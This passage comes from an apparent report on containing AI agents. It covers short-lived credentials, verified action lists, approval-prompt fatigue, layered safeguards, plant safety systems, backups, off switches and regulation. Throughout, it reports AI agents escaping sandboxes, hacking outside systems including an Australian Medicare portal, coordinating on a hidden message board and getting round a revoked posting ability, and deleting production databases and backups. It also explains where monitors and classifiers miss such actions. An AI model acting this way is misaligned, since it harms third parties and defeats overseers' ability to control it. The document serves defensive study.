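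### Narrow credentials that expire

A stolen credential works only until it expires or is cancelled, so a shorter lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. OpenAI's package service issued year-long tokens to anonymous users during the July incident. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a token for one session, which can expire or be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. For handling untrusted content, Anthropic recommends another design, in which a separate program adds the credential after the request leaves the agent, so the agent never holds it.

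Hiding a credential from an agent leaves the credential's permissions unchanged. If the hidden key can delete a database and the separate program forwards every request, the agent can still delete the database. Expiry also depends on the system that issues the tokens, so it did not stop OpenAI's agents once they held the package service's signing key. Narrow rights also interrupt everyday work, because the agent has to stop and ask whenever its task changes.

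### A fixed list of actions

An organisation can also withhold the shell and give the agent a short list of typed actions, meaning that each action accepts only specified kinds of input. A refund action, for example, might accept only an order number and an amount. The agent then can't do anything its designer didn't include, but the drawback is that this rules out useful actions as well as harmful ones.

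Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, show how to prove that the software enforcing such a list never lets a forbidden action through. They tested the method on PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The argument runs as follows:

1. Replace the AI model with a procedure that may output any action on the list, in any order. The proof assumes nothing about the model's training, intentions or ability.
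2. Write down the policy. For PocketFlow, the agent may read files only inside one folder, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps.
3. Describe a simplified version of the enforcing layer and prove that it obeys the policy whatever action it receives. Refusing an action counts as a step with no outside effect.
4. Prove that every step of a detailed model of the real layer matches a step of the simplified one. The two start out matched and each step keeps them matched, so the detailed version obeys the policy too.

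The step limit shows why a proof is stronger than testing. Suppose the limit is 100. The counter starts at 0, and the layer acts only while the counter is below 100, adding one each time. The counter therefore can't pass 100 for any sequence of outputs, whereas a test tries only some sequences.

Moon and Varshney had AI models write the specifications and proofs for two example agents in four runs, then checked them with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. As far as Moon and Varshney know, nobody had formally verified an agent framework before.

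The guarantee holds only if everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified layer, a condition called effect exclusivity. A flaw in the operating system could break this condition. Including a shell in the list of allowed actions would not break it, but would make the guarantee nearly useless, because a shell can do almost anything. The coding and hacking agents in the 2026 incidents all needed something like a shell, so the method suits a refund agent much better than it would have suited them.

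A proof can also succeed without protecting anything. Moon and Varshney normally hid the code from the step that wrote the safety rules, so that the AI would not write a specification that merely described the existing code. When they let that step see one agent's code, the AI left part of the specification blank, and the corresponding safety rule was true only because it had nothing to apply to. The specification still passed all three of their quality checks, including one that planted an error in the proof. PocketFlow's list also has only four kinds of action, and the method has not yet been shown to work on a framework with dozens.

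### Delays and spending limits

Delaying an action gives people time to object. If Railway's 48-hour undo period had covered deletions by software in April, PocketOS could have restored its database almost at once. Delays are a nuisance when speed matters, such as when a company has to remove leaked personal data, and they achieve nothing if nobody checks during the waiting period. They can't prevent disclosure unless the system holds the message before sending it.

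Spending limits cap the money, the number of actions or the amount of text a model may use. They matter because OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. But these limits stop good work as well as bad. Raftari argues that an agent should be able to continue only while it is making progress and has authority to do so, and that a blocked agent needs a permitted way to stop. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution, which removes one reason for an agent to search elsewhere.

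Limits on each agent fail when there are many agents, since a thousand agents with $20 each can spend $20,000. Individual limits also encouraged risk-taking at OpenAI, where coordinating agents pushed dangerous experiments onto agents with little budget left. A limit on the whole group would have avoided this.

### Human approval

Requiring human approval before anything irreversible seems sensible because a person can notice problems that no rule foresaw, but people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate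 was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A classifier, a second AI model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, the gap is too large for these two facts to explain easily.

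An independent study found that people were more careful, but they still approved many actions they hadn't asked for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these excess actions. Another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 67% of the excess actions they were asked about.

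The difference held for an irreversible act. When asked to approve permanently deleting an old work timesheet, 35% of the first group agreed, compared with 59% of the rule-setters who saw the prompt. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because rule-setters who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompt and Yan assigned all the late recruits to the rule-setting group. But setting a rule to "ask" clearly did not make people strict when the prompt appeared.

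Approval prompts don't always show users what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files (some reports had both problems). A prompt to run a short script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working more than growing trust. It suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

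Better wording won't help if the harm comes from a combination of steps, such as reading a customer list and then sending an email. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that refuses clearly dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether people can undo them and how much damage they could do. Some products described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask only when an operation would cross the sandbox boundary, or ask the user to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84%, which would turn 100 prompts into 16. Anthropic's experiment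 suggests that reviewers would still be in their more attentive period at 16 prompts, but even in that period they caught only about one dangerous command in six.

Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual commands, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. An organisation can also test its reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes planting wrong proposals among real ones, blocking the planted ones before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve proposals as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the organisation's policy states.

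### Why layers have to fail independently

Because every safeguard fails sometimes, organisations use several. Two layers that each let through 1% of harmful actions both fail only once in 10,000 times if they are independent. Now suppose that half of each layer's failures have a common cause, such as a stolen administrator key that switches off both. Let *c* be the chance of the common cause and *q* the chance that a layer fails without it:

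*P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q²*

With *c* at 0.5%, *q* is also about 0.5%, and both layers fail together about once in 200 times, 50 times the rate calculated for independent layers. Adding a third layer that shares the weakness barely changes this. If the common cause is reduced to 0.05% while each layer's total failure rate stays at 1%, two layers fail together only about once in 1,700 times. Separating existing layers can therefore be better than adding another.

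Anthropic's retrospective tests revealed a real common-cause failure, in which the same mistaken argument defeated both the model's own restraint and the monitor meant to check it. The after-the-fact monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, flagging only about 1% of the actions in it, but it flagged about 50% once Anthropic removed the model's reasoning.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode avoids this by design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. In the three incidents Anthropic studied closely, the classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The last figure may be low because the attack resembled a normal hacking exercise, which the classifier's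 instructions allowed.

The two systems therefore mostly missed different incidents. The monitor flagged the research model's attack, though probably only because the model had written about the harm it caused, and the classifier would have stopped Mythos 5. Together they cover all three incidents, but only the classifier acts before the damage is done.

A vague request from the user can mislead the agent and the classifier in the same way. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Both Anthropic's design account and its later announcement still recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure. Monitoring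 in general can catch only what it records and recognises, often after the action has taken effect.

Anthropic's public filters against cyber misuse would have blocked all three incidents. The task instructions described an attack exercise, which was enough to trigger the filters, so they would have stopped the tests before anything went wrong. When applied only to the models' actions, the filters still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript. But a laboratory has to turn such filters off while it measures hacking ability, even though those tests need this protection most.

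### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's sandbox and its outbound controls shared a weakness because both trusted the package service. On 20 July the company began cutting the service off from its research sandboxes, and it later removed the service completely. In the new design, high-risk code runs in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. This code may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service that certain tasks need. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services.

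OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes an offline environment for training and testing its most advanced models. The company had its strongest models attack the environment's boundaries, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks. A search like this can't establish that no weaknesses remain. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, since isolated environments alone had not contained the models.

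OpenAI also tested how much its models' behaviour depends on the instructions and software around them. It built an evaluation to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software from the company's public products instead of the simpler set-up OpenAI uses for research models. In another preliminary experiment, an automatic reviewer from OpenAI's coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs from the incident that OpenAI tested.

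The hundredfold reduction would be a large gain for little effort if it holds up, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and writes that the rate "can" drop by that much, which may describe the best case. The result also doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the instructions and how much from the software. The remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If a hypothetical 30% of runs had attempted a compromise before, 30 in every 10,000 would still do so afterwards. A single success was enough to help hundreds of other agents in July.

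Anthropic admitted that its tests had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It has since built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In retrospective tests, it reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, though Anthropic had designed it with those incidents in mind. Anthropic also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. For this work, it suspended its external hacking tests of unreleased models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

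Prompts should now state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), which is an easy change to make. An instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, whereas a claim becomes false, and the model may then take the working connection as evidence that everything it sees is simulated.

### Which safeguards would have stopped which incidents

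The automatic review is the only safeguard that anyone has put in place and rerun these incidents with, so most of the matches in this table are judgments based on the published accounts. These judgments assume that the safeguard itself worked.

| Safeguard | Would probably have stopped | Would probably not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No network connection | The attacks by agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and AISI | The PocketOS deletion and the gym cancellation, because both agents needed a connection to do their work |
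| Separate machines and networks | OpenAI's message board and its agents' way out, if each sandbox had had its own offline store of packages | Anthropic's attacks, if the separate network was still open to the internet |
| Approved destinations only | The Anthropic and Google attacks | AISI's malicious code submission, if GitHub was on the list |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | The PocketOS deletion, and much of the spread inside Hugging Face | Entry through weak passwords or missing logins |
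| Fixed list of actions | The PocketOS deletion and the gym cancellation | The hacking tests, which needed a shell |
| Delay before deletion | The PocketOS data loss | The disclosure of Hugging Face's secrets |
| Spending limits | Some of the later activity at OpenAI, and part of the early Opus 4.6 run | The PocketOS deletion, which took one command |
| Human approval | The gym cancellation and the PocketOS deletion, if the person read the request | OpenAI's attack, which involved far too many actions for people to check |
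| Automatic review of each action | The Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 attacks in Anthropic's tests, and most of the dangerous actions in the OpenAI runs tested | The attack by Anthropic's internal research model |

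## Limiting physical damage and keeping recovery possible

Any limit on an agent's access can fail, so operators also need protection that works after the agent has sent a harmful command. In a plant, separate equipment can stop the command from breaking machinery or hurting people. Recovering data depends on having copies that the agent could not reach.

### Safety systems the agent cannot alter

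A chemical plant's ordinary control system keeps pressures, temperatures and levels where operators want them. Many plants also have a safety instrumented system (SIS), which stays idle until a reading passes a fixed limit, then closes a valve or stops a pump. It has its own sensors, logic and valves. E2G's *Engineering 101* explains that the international standard IEC 61511 requires this independence because the failure of a shared part can disable both systems at once. In the earlier water company example, the agent left the pumps off because a level sensor was stuck, and a safety system that used the same sensor would have failed in the same way.

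The agent must also be unable to change the safety limits. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant with the Triton malware. A physical key on the controllers can block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allows changes. The malware caused a fault, the safety system shut the plant down, and an investigation then uncovered the intrusion.

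Some suppliers combine control and safety in one system. ABB, which sells such a product, argues that software and hardware design can keep the two functions separate inside it. It acknowledges that suppliers disagree about this. Physical separation has one advantage for a plant that connects an AI agent: an inspector can check it by following the cables.

An agent can make a safety instrumented system (SIS) inadequate without altering it. Engineers decide how reliable an SIS must be by estimating how often the ordinary controls will fail and how much protection the other safeguards give. Suppose the controls let a vessel reach a dangerous pressure once in 50 years, and the SIS fails to act one time in 100. The vessel then bursts about once in 5,000 years. If an agent's mistakes raise the frequency of dangerous pressure to once in five years, the vessel bursts about once in 500 years, even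 though the SIS is as reliable as before. Engineers therefore have to redo the calculation when they connect an agent, but nobody yet has a reliable figure for the agent's error rate.

Some safeguards don't involve a computer. The engineering company Kenexis (2018) lists pressure relief systems and emergency isolation valves among the standard safeguards in process plants. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes the spring, so no command can prevent it. Equipment size can also limit the damage. If a waterworks installs a chlorine pump too small to reach a harmful concentration even at full speed, an agent can't use it to poison anyone. But the same pump may be too small when the water needs unusually heavy treatment.

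### Setting the limit on a tank

A safety system has to act before the danger point, because sensors and valves take time. For a filling tank, the highest safe trip level, at which the system starts to close the inlet, is:

*trip level = overflow level − (fastest rise × reaction time) − sensor error*

In an invented example, a tank overflows at 5.00 metres and a pump raises the water level by 1 centimetre a second. The safety system takes 3 seconds to register that the water has reached the trip level and another 12 seconds to close the valve, so the water can rise 15 centimetres above that level. The sensor may also read 5 centimetres too low. The trip level can therefore be no higher than 4.80 metres, and the engineers choose 4.70 to leave a margin of 10 centimetres.

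Later, the company gives an agent control of a second pump of the same size. With both running, the water rises 30 centimetres before the valve closes. If the sensor reads 5 centimetres low, the system trips at a true level of 4.75 metres and the water would rise to 5.05 metres, so the tank overflows. The safety system works as its designers intended, but they had assumed there would be only one pump.

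Relying on an operator instead would require a much larger margin. If they need three minutes to notice the alarm and close the valve, the alarm has to sound at 3.15 metres, which leaves more than a third of the tank unusable.

### Handing control to a simpler system

An SIS usually stops a process, but some processes have to keep going. In runtime assurance, a simple backup controller takes over from a complex one when the process nears a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the pilot was the complex controller. A student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio three times for him to recover. During the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the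 aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The monitor in such a system checks whether the backup could still keep the process safe if it took over now. This is stricter than checking whether anything has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid it. The monitor has to switch to the backup earlier, while the brakes can still stop the car.

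This design suits AI because engineers can verify the monitor and the backup without understanding the complex controller. They also don't have to repeat that work when someone replaces the controller, which matters because AI developers often replace their models. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) goes further, replacing advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. In its case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

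*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to systems that include large AI models. The model proposes actions, but it may carry them out only while the monitor finds that the safety conditions are met. The system can also reject or modify a single action and leave the model in control. The paper is a research agenda, so it gives no evidence of how well this works when a language model runs real equipment.

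The monitor cannot check every safety property. Zheng and colleagues note that some involve physical states that no sensor measures, and others take too long to calculate. Someone also has to turn an instruction like "maintain a safe distance" into exact conditions. The guarantee holds only as far as the engineers' model of the plant is accurate. A city's water network is probably harder to model than a falling aircraft because it has old pipes and unrecorded valves.

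A second copy of the same AI model would make a poor backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to faults in their shared design. *GURU* (2026) describes the same concern about digital controls in nuclear plants, because a software fault exists in every identical copy. The established defence is to use a backup with a different design.

### Letting data out but no commands in

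If an agent only gives advice, the plant can send it data over a link that carries nothing back. In one common design, an optical cable has a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can reverse the direction. CISA recommends pushing data out of the industrial network in this way instead of giving an AI system standing access to that network.

At the Monterrey water utility, the server that Claude singled out passed data to the offices and let users control equipment. If the utility had sent its data one way to a server with no control functions, an attacker who guessed the password would have gained access to information but not to the pumps.

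One-way links also block useful traffic. The receiver can't request lost data again, and engineers need another route for software updates and remote repairs, which can give attackers an unguarded entry point. The link doesn't protect against bad advice either, since an operator can still type the agent's recommendation into the control system. The exported data can also be sensitive, and CISA warns that attackers can use centralised plant data to plan more targeted damage.

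### CISA's failsafe recommendations

The fourth principle of CISA's 2025 guidance assumes that AI systems will sometimes fail. It recommends that operators list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log inputs and outputs, and define safe behaviour in advance. Operators should then update their existing safety and emergency procedures to cover the new ways AI can fail and the steps for bypassing or replacing it. Elsewhere, the guidance recommends setting performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and signing contracts that let the operator, not the vendor, decide when to disable AI features.

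Where an AI system actively changes control logic, CISA wants triggers, such as safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors, that bring a person into the decision. Human review suits a process that changes over minutes or hours. In a collapse as fast as the Iberian one, the trigger would have to start an automatic response instead.

The guidance sets no thresholds or time limits, which is understandable because it covers dams, power stations and waterworks. But it leaves the hardest engineering to each operator, so a plant could have a written bypass procedure that nobody has timed.

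### Running a plant by hand

Manual control worked in Ukraine in December 2015, when intruders took over the control systems of three electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The intruders had also overwritten the software in devices that linked the substations to the control rooms, so the companies had only limited remote control long afterwards.

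Those companies had switches that a person could operate and staff who knew the equipment. Automation tends to erode both. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators in practice, but still requires them to handle the situations it can't. An operator who has to take over from an AI agent may be out of practice after a year of only watching it.

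CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against their own senses and vibration, temperature or voltage readings, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. It also argues that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their skills. This is plausible if people actually make the decisions, but much less so if they approve nearly everything, as most users of coding agents do.

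Manual operation takes enough people as well as the right skills. As an illustration with invented figures, a water company has 40 pumping stations, each of which needs a visit every four hours when the automation is off. If a crew takes 40 minutes per station, including travel, it can cover six stations in that time. The company therefore needs seven crews at once, or 21 a day in eight-hour shifts. If it has cut its field staff to three crews because the agent saves labour, it no longer has a manual fallback, even if its emergency plan includes one. Any operator could do the same calculation with its own figures.

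### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup is useful only if whatever destroyed the original could not also destroy the copy. An offline backup, such as a tape in a cupboard, has no connection that an agent could use. An unalterable backup stays connected, but the storage system prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting it before a set date.

In the PocketOS case, a single request from the agent affected both the live database and the backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists all of them as deleted, but Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable. Either way, PocketOS could not recover its data with its own access and had to rely on its host, Railway. Railway has since added a delay before it deletes backups too.

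Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to the production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, losing months of work.

A recovery plan that looks sound can fail when the same credentials give access to both the live data and its backups. In *Who Deleted the Backups?* (2026), an invented training exercise by Synergetic Solutions, someone uses an administrator's credentials to encrypt a payroll company's database. The plan is to restore a recent copy, but the same credentials were used to delete every copy 11 minutes before the monitoring system alerted an engineer. Suppose restoring from intact backups works 98% of the time. If one failure in five also destroys the backups, recovery succeeds only about 78% of the time (0.8 × 0.98), and the share of failures with permanent loss rises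 from 2% to about 22%.

In 2017, the shipping company Maersk nearly lost the directory of users and permissions it needed to rebuild its network. The servers that held the directory acted as backups for each other, so the NotPetya worm destroyed nearly all the copies together. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it. With that copy, Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days.

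Even unalterable backups don't help if the clean copies expire before anyone notices the damage. Anthropic discovered in August that one of its models had entered an outsider's machine in January. If an agent had quietly changed a company's records that January, and the company kept backups for 90 days, every copy left in August would have contained the changes. Keeping older copies costs money, and it conflicts with any duty to delete personal data.

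### Staging changes and rolling them back

Restoring from a backup loses everything since the last copy, so it is better to stop a bad change before it reaches the whole system. Abdelwahab's principle is to make destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. Railway's dashboard collects changes into a batch that the user can inspect and discard before any of them take effect, though this inspection has the same weakness as any approval prompt.

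Applying a change to a few machines first can limit the damage from a fault even if no one has reviewed the change. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers in 2024. If the company had first sent it to 1% of them and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the failures would have been obvious. An agent that adjusts pumps could try a new setting at one station before using it at 40. This works less well for harm that takes weeks to show, and restoring the old setting does not bring back water that has already left the plant.

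### Rebuilding from a trusted state

After an intrusion, restoring the data isn't enough, because the agent may have left programs behind and stolen keys. Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised its users to do the same. It also checked the packaged software it builds its systems from, because if the agents had tampered with it, every rebuilt machine would have contained their changes.

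The company used AI agents in its own investigation to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. It switched to an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, and recommends that other defenders have such a model ready before an incident.

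OpenAI's first rebuild produced a clean service that still allowed the behaviour behind the original problem, because the investigation had fallen short. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not know that agents had built a message board. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had also revoked the agents' ability to post messages, but that the agents found a way around this.

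The second response, from 19 July, went much further. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and started rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. This was a research system that the company could take offline. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes in POWER that AI may need minutes to exploit a weakness, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an incident. He recommends regularly saving a known safe state of each system. His company sells industrial security, but the advice is sensible because operators can't restore a plant to a state that nobody recorded.

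### What an off switch has to cut

A complete off switch has to cut more than the AI model. OpenAI's measures show how much was involved in one case:

| What to cut | What can happen if it stays | What OpenAI did in July |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | New runs of the agent continue the work | Stopped the test's active runs, then blocked it from starting at all |
| Credentials | Someone with a stolen key returns | Removed administrator accounts that agents had created |
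| Network paths | Planted software receives orders or sends out data | At first denied all outbound access to programs in the affected environment |
| Queued actions | Scheduled jobs, payments and planted programs still run | Shut down programs that agents had started, and wiped machines |

OpenAI also moved the model's files to restricted storage. The order of these steps matters because if staff replace the credentials while the agent can still read where they are stored, it can collect the new ones.

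Commercial off switches so far cover only part of this. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike released an "AI Kill Switch", which it describes as a quick way to control access to AI models and a foundation for broader containment. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that it can cut an agent off from its model at a gateway, but that controls over devices, cloud systems, accounts and applications are still in development. A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, also concerns the first row of the table. According to Entrepreneur, it would require AI companies to be able to shut down or throttle their models.

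### Why infrastructure needs a fallback

Stopping the controller of a power station or waterworks can make the plant more dangerous. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital from one power line to another, and someone shuts the agent down after it has opened the first switch but before it has closed the second. The hospital then has no supply from either line. Similarly, if an agent has just set a chemical pump to four times its normal rate, cutting the agent's connection leaves the pump running at that rate, because the last command is still in effect.

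The fallback has to take control and return the equipment to known settings. Commonly, the controller sends a signal every few seconds, and a timer switches to the fallback if the signal stops. This works well for a crash or a cut cable, but not for an agent that keeps sending the signal along with bad commands, so the plant also needs a monitor that checks the process itself.

The safest response to a failure depends on the process. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car can brake to a halt, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it has to fly in safe circles. A water tank that supplies a town needs a simple float switch that turns the pumps on when the level falls too low, because switching everything off would cause a shortage. That switch would also have protected the town with the stuck sensor.

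An action that is safe at one site can be dangerous if many sites take it together, as when generators on the Iberian grid disconnected. A developer shutting down a widely used AI model could have a similar effect, because every utility that depended on the model would need its fallback in the same minute. Each fallback has to work without the developer's help.

Operators also have to decide when the agent gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional design, the backup never gives up control once it has taken over. The paper's design retrains the complex controller and can return control to it, and was tested on an artificial pancreas, among other systems. Returning control as soon as a reading looks normal keeps performance high, but a faulty agent could then repeatedly drive the process to its limit. Waiting for a person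 to approve the return is safer, if the backup can run the plant for as long as that takes.

### What recovery leaves undone

None of these measures can make a disclosed secret private again or undo the harm to someone who has drunk badly treated water. A safety system also acts only when a reading crosses a limit its designers chose. If an agent slightly underdoses a town's water for months while keeping every reading within range, no valve closes, and the backups contain only records of normal operation.

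The evidence that recovery works comes mostly from intrusions by people and failures in ordinary computing. Ukraine restored its power by hand. Maersk rebuilt its network and PocketOS recovered its data, but both relied on copies they had not planned to use. Runtime assurance has saved a pilot, but an aircraft heading for the ground is an unusually clear danger with a well-understood remedy. There appears to be no public record of a utility removing an AI agent from live control of its equipment and measuring how long the staff and the fallback could maintain service. A utility could run that drill on a quiet night, with the agent working normally, before it has to in an emergency.

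## Laws, official guidance and incident reporting

In most industries, an organisation can connect an agent to its own systems without asking anyone outside. Sometimes a single employee makes the decision by creating an access token. This can affect people who had no say in it. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and the open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured had nothing to do with AISI. In the earlier water company example, the town bore most of the risk from an agent the company chose.

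Lawsuits can shift some of that cost back to whoever made the decision, but only if the victims know what happened. The first two companies that Anthropic reached about its incidents had not noticed them. Many legal systems also make it hard to recover purely financial losses from a stranger.

### Advice from six cyber agencies

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories. The right-hand column of this table adds an example of each, most of which happened after the guidance came out.

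| Category | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or someone takes over its identity | The PocketOS token, which its owner thought could only manage web domains |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | OpenAI's shared package service |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | The cancelled place on the gym's waiting list |
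| Structural | An error spreads between connected agents and tools | The message board that passed one agent's discovery to hundreds |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace which part of the system caused an action | Several agents jointly approve a wrong payment (the agencies' own hypothetical) |

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They say organisations should start with little autonomy, extend it as evidence accumulates and withdraw it after failures. People should decide in advance which actions need approval, because an agent making that decision could exempt its own actions. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs to exist, because eliminating it may be safer than automating it. Until standards mature, they recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility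 and risk containment over efficiency gains".

None of this is binding. The document contains recommendations and a legal disclaimer, and an operator who ignores it faces no penalty under it.

Another weakness of the advice is that a low-risk task doesn't guarantee a low-risk agent. An agent assigned to look up public statistics, for example, may be able to reach far more than that.

### The Medicare portal breach

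An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system while doing this kind of research. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to the Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme.

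The agent got past the boundary between the service's public reporting page and the server behind it. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of the program's files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

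OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, using an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

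A legal deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of 12 August, the notice would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks sooner, but the 54 days before 12 August would have stayed the same. OpenAI found this breach by searching its own old records. A deadline that starts at discovery can discourage a company from looking, unless the law also requires it to monitor its agents.

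Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the notice took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to a parliamentary committee, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) then examined how both sides had responded. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also criticised the government's procedures, which worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a novel incident like this one. Technical staff treated the email as an ordinary vulnerability report, so senior officials learned of the wider implications late.

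On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government quickly. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so these duties do not exist yet.

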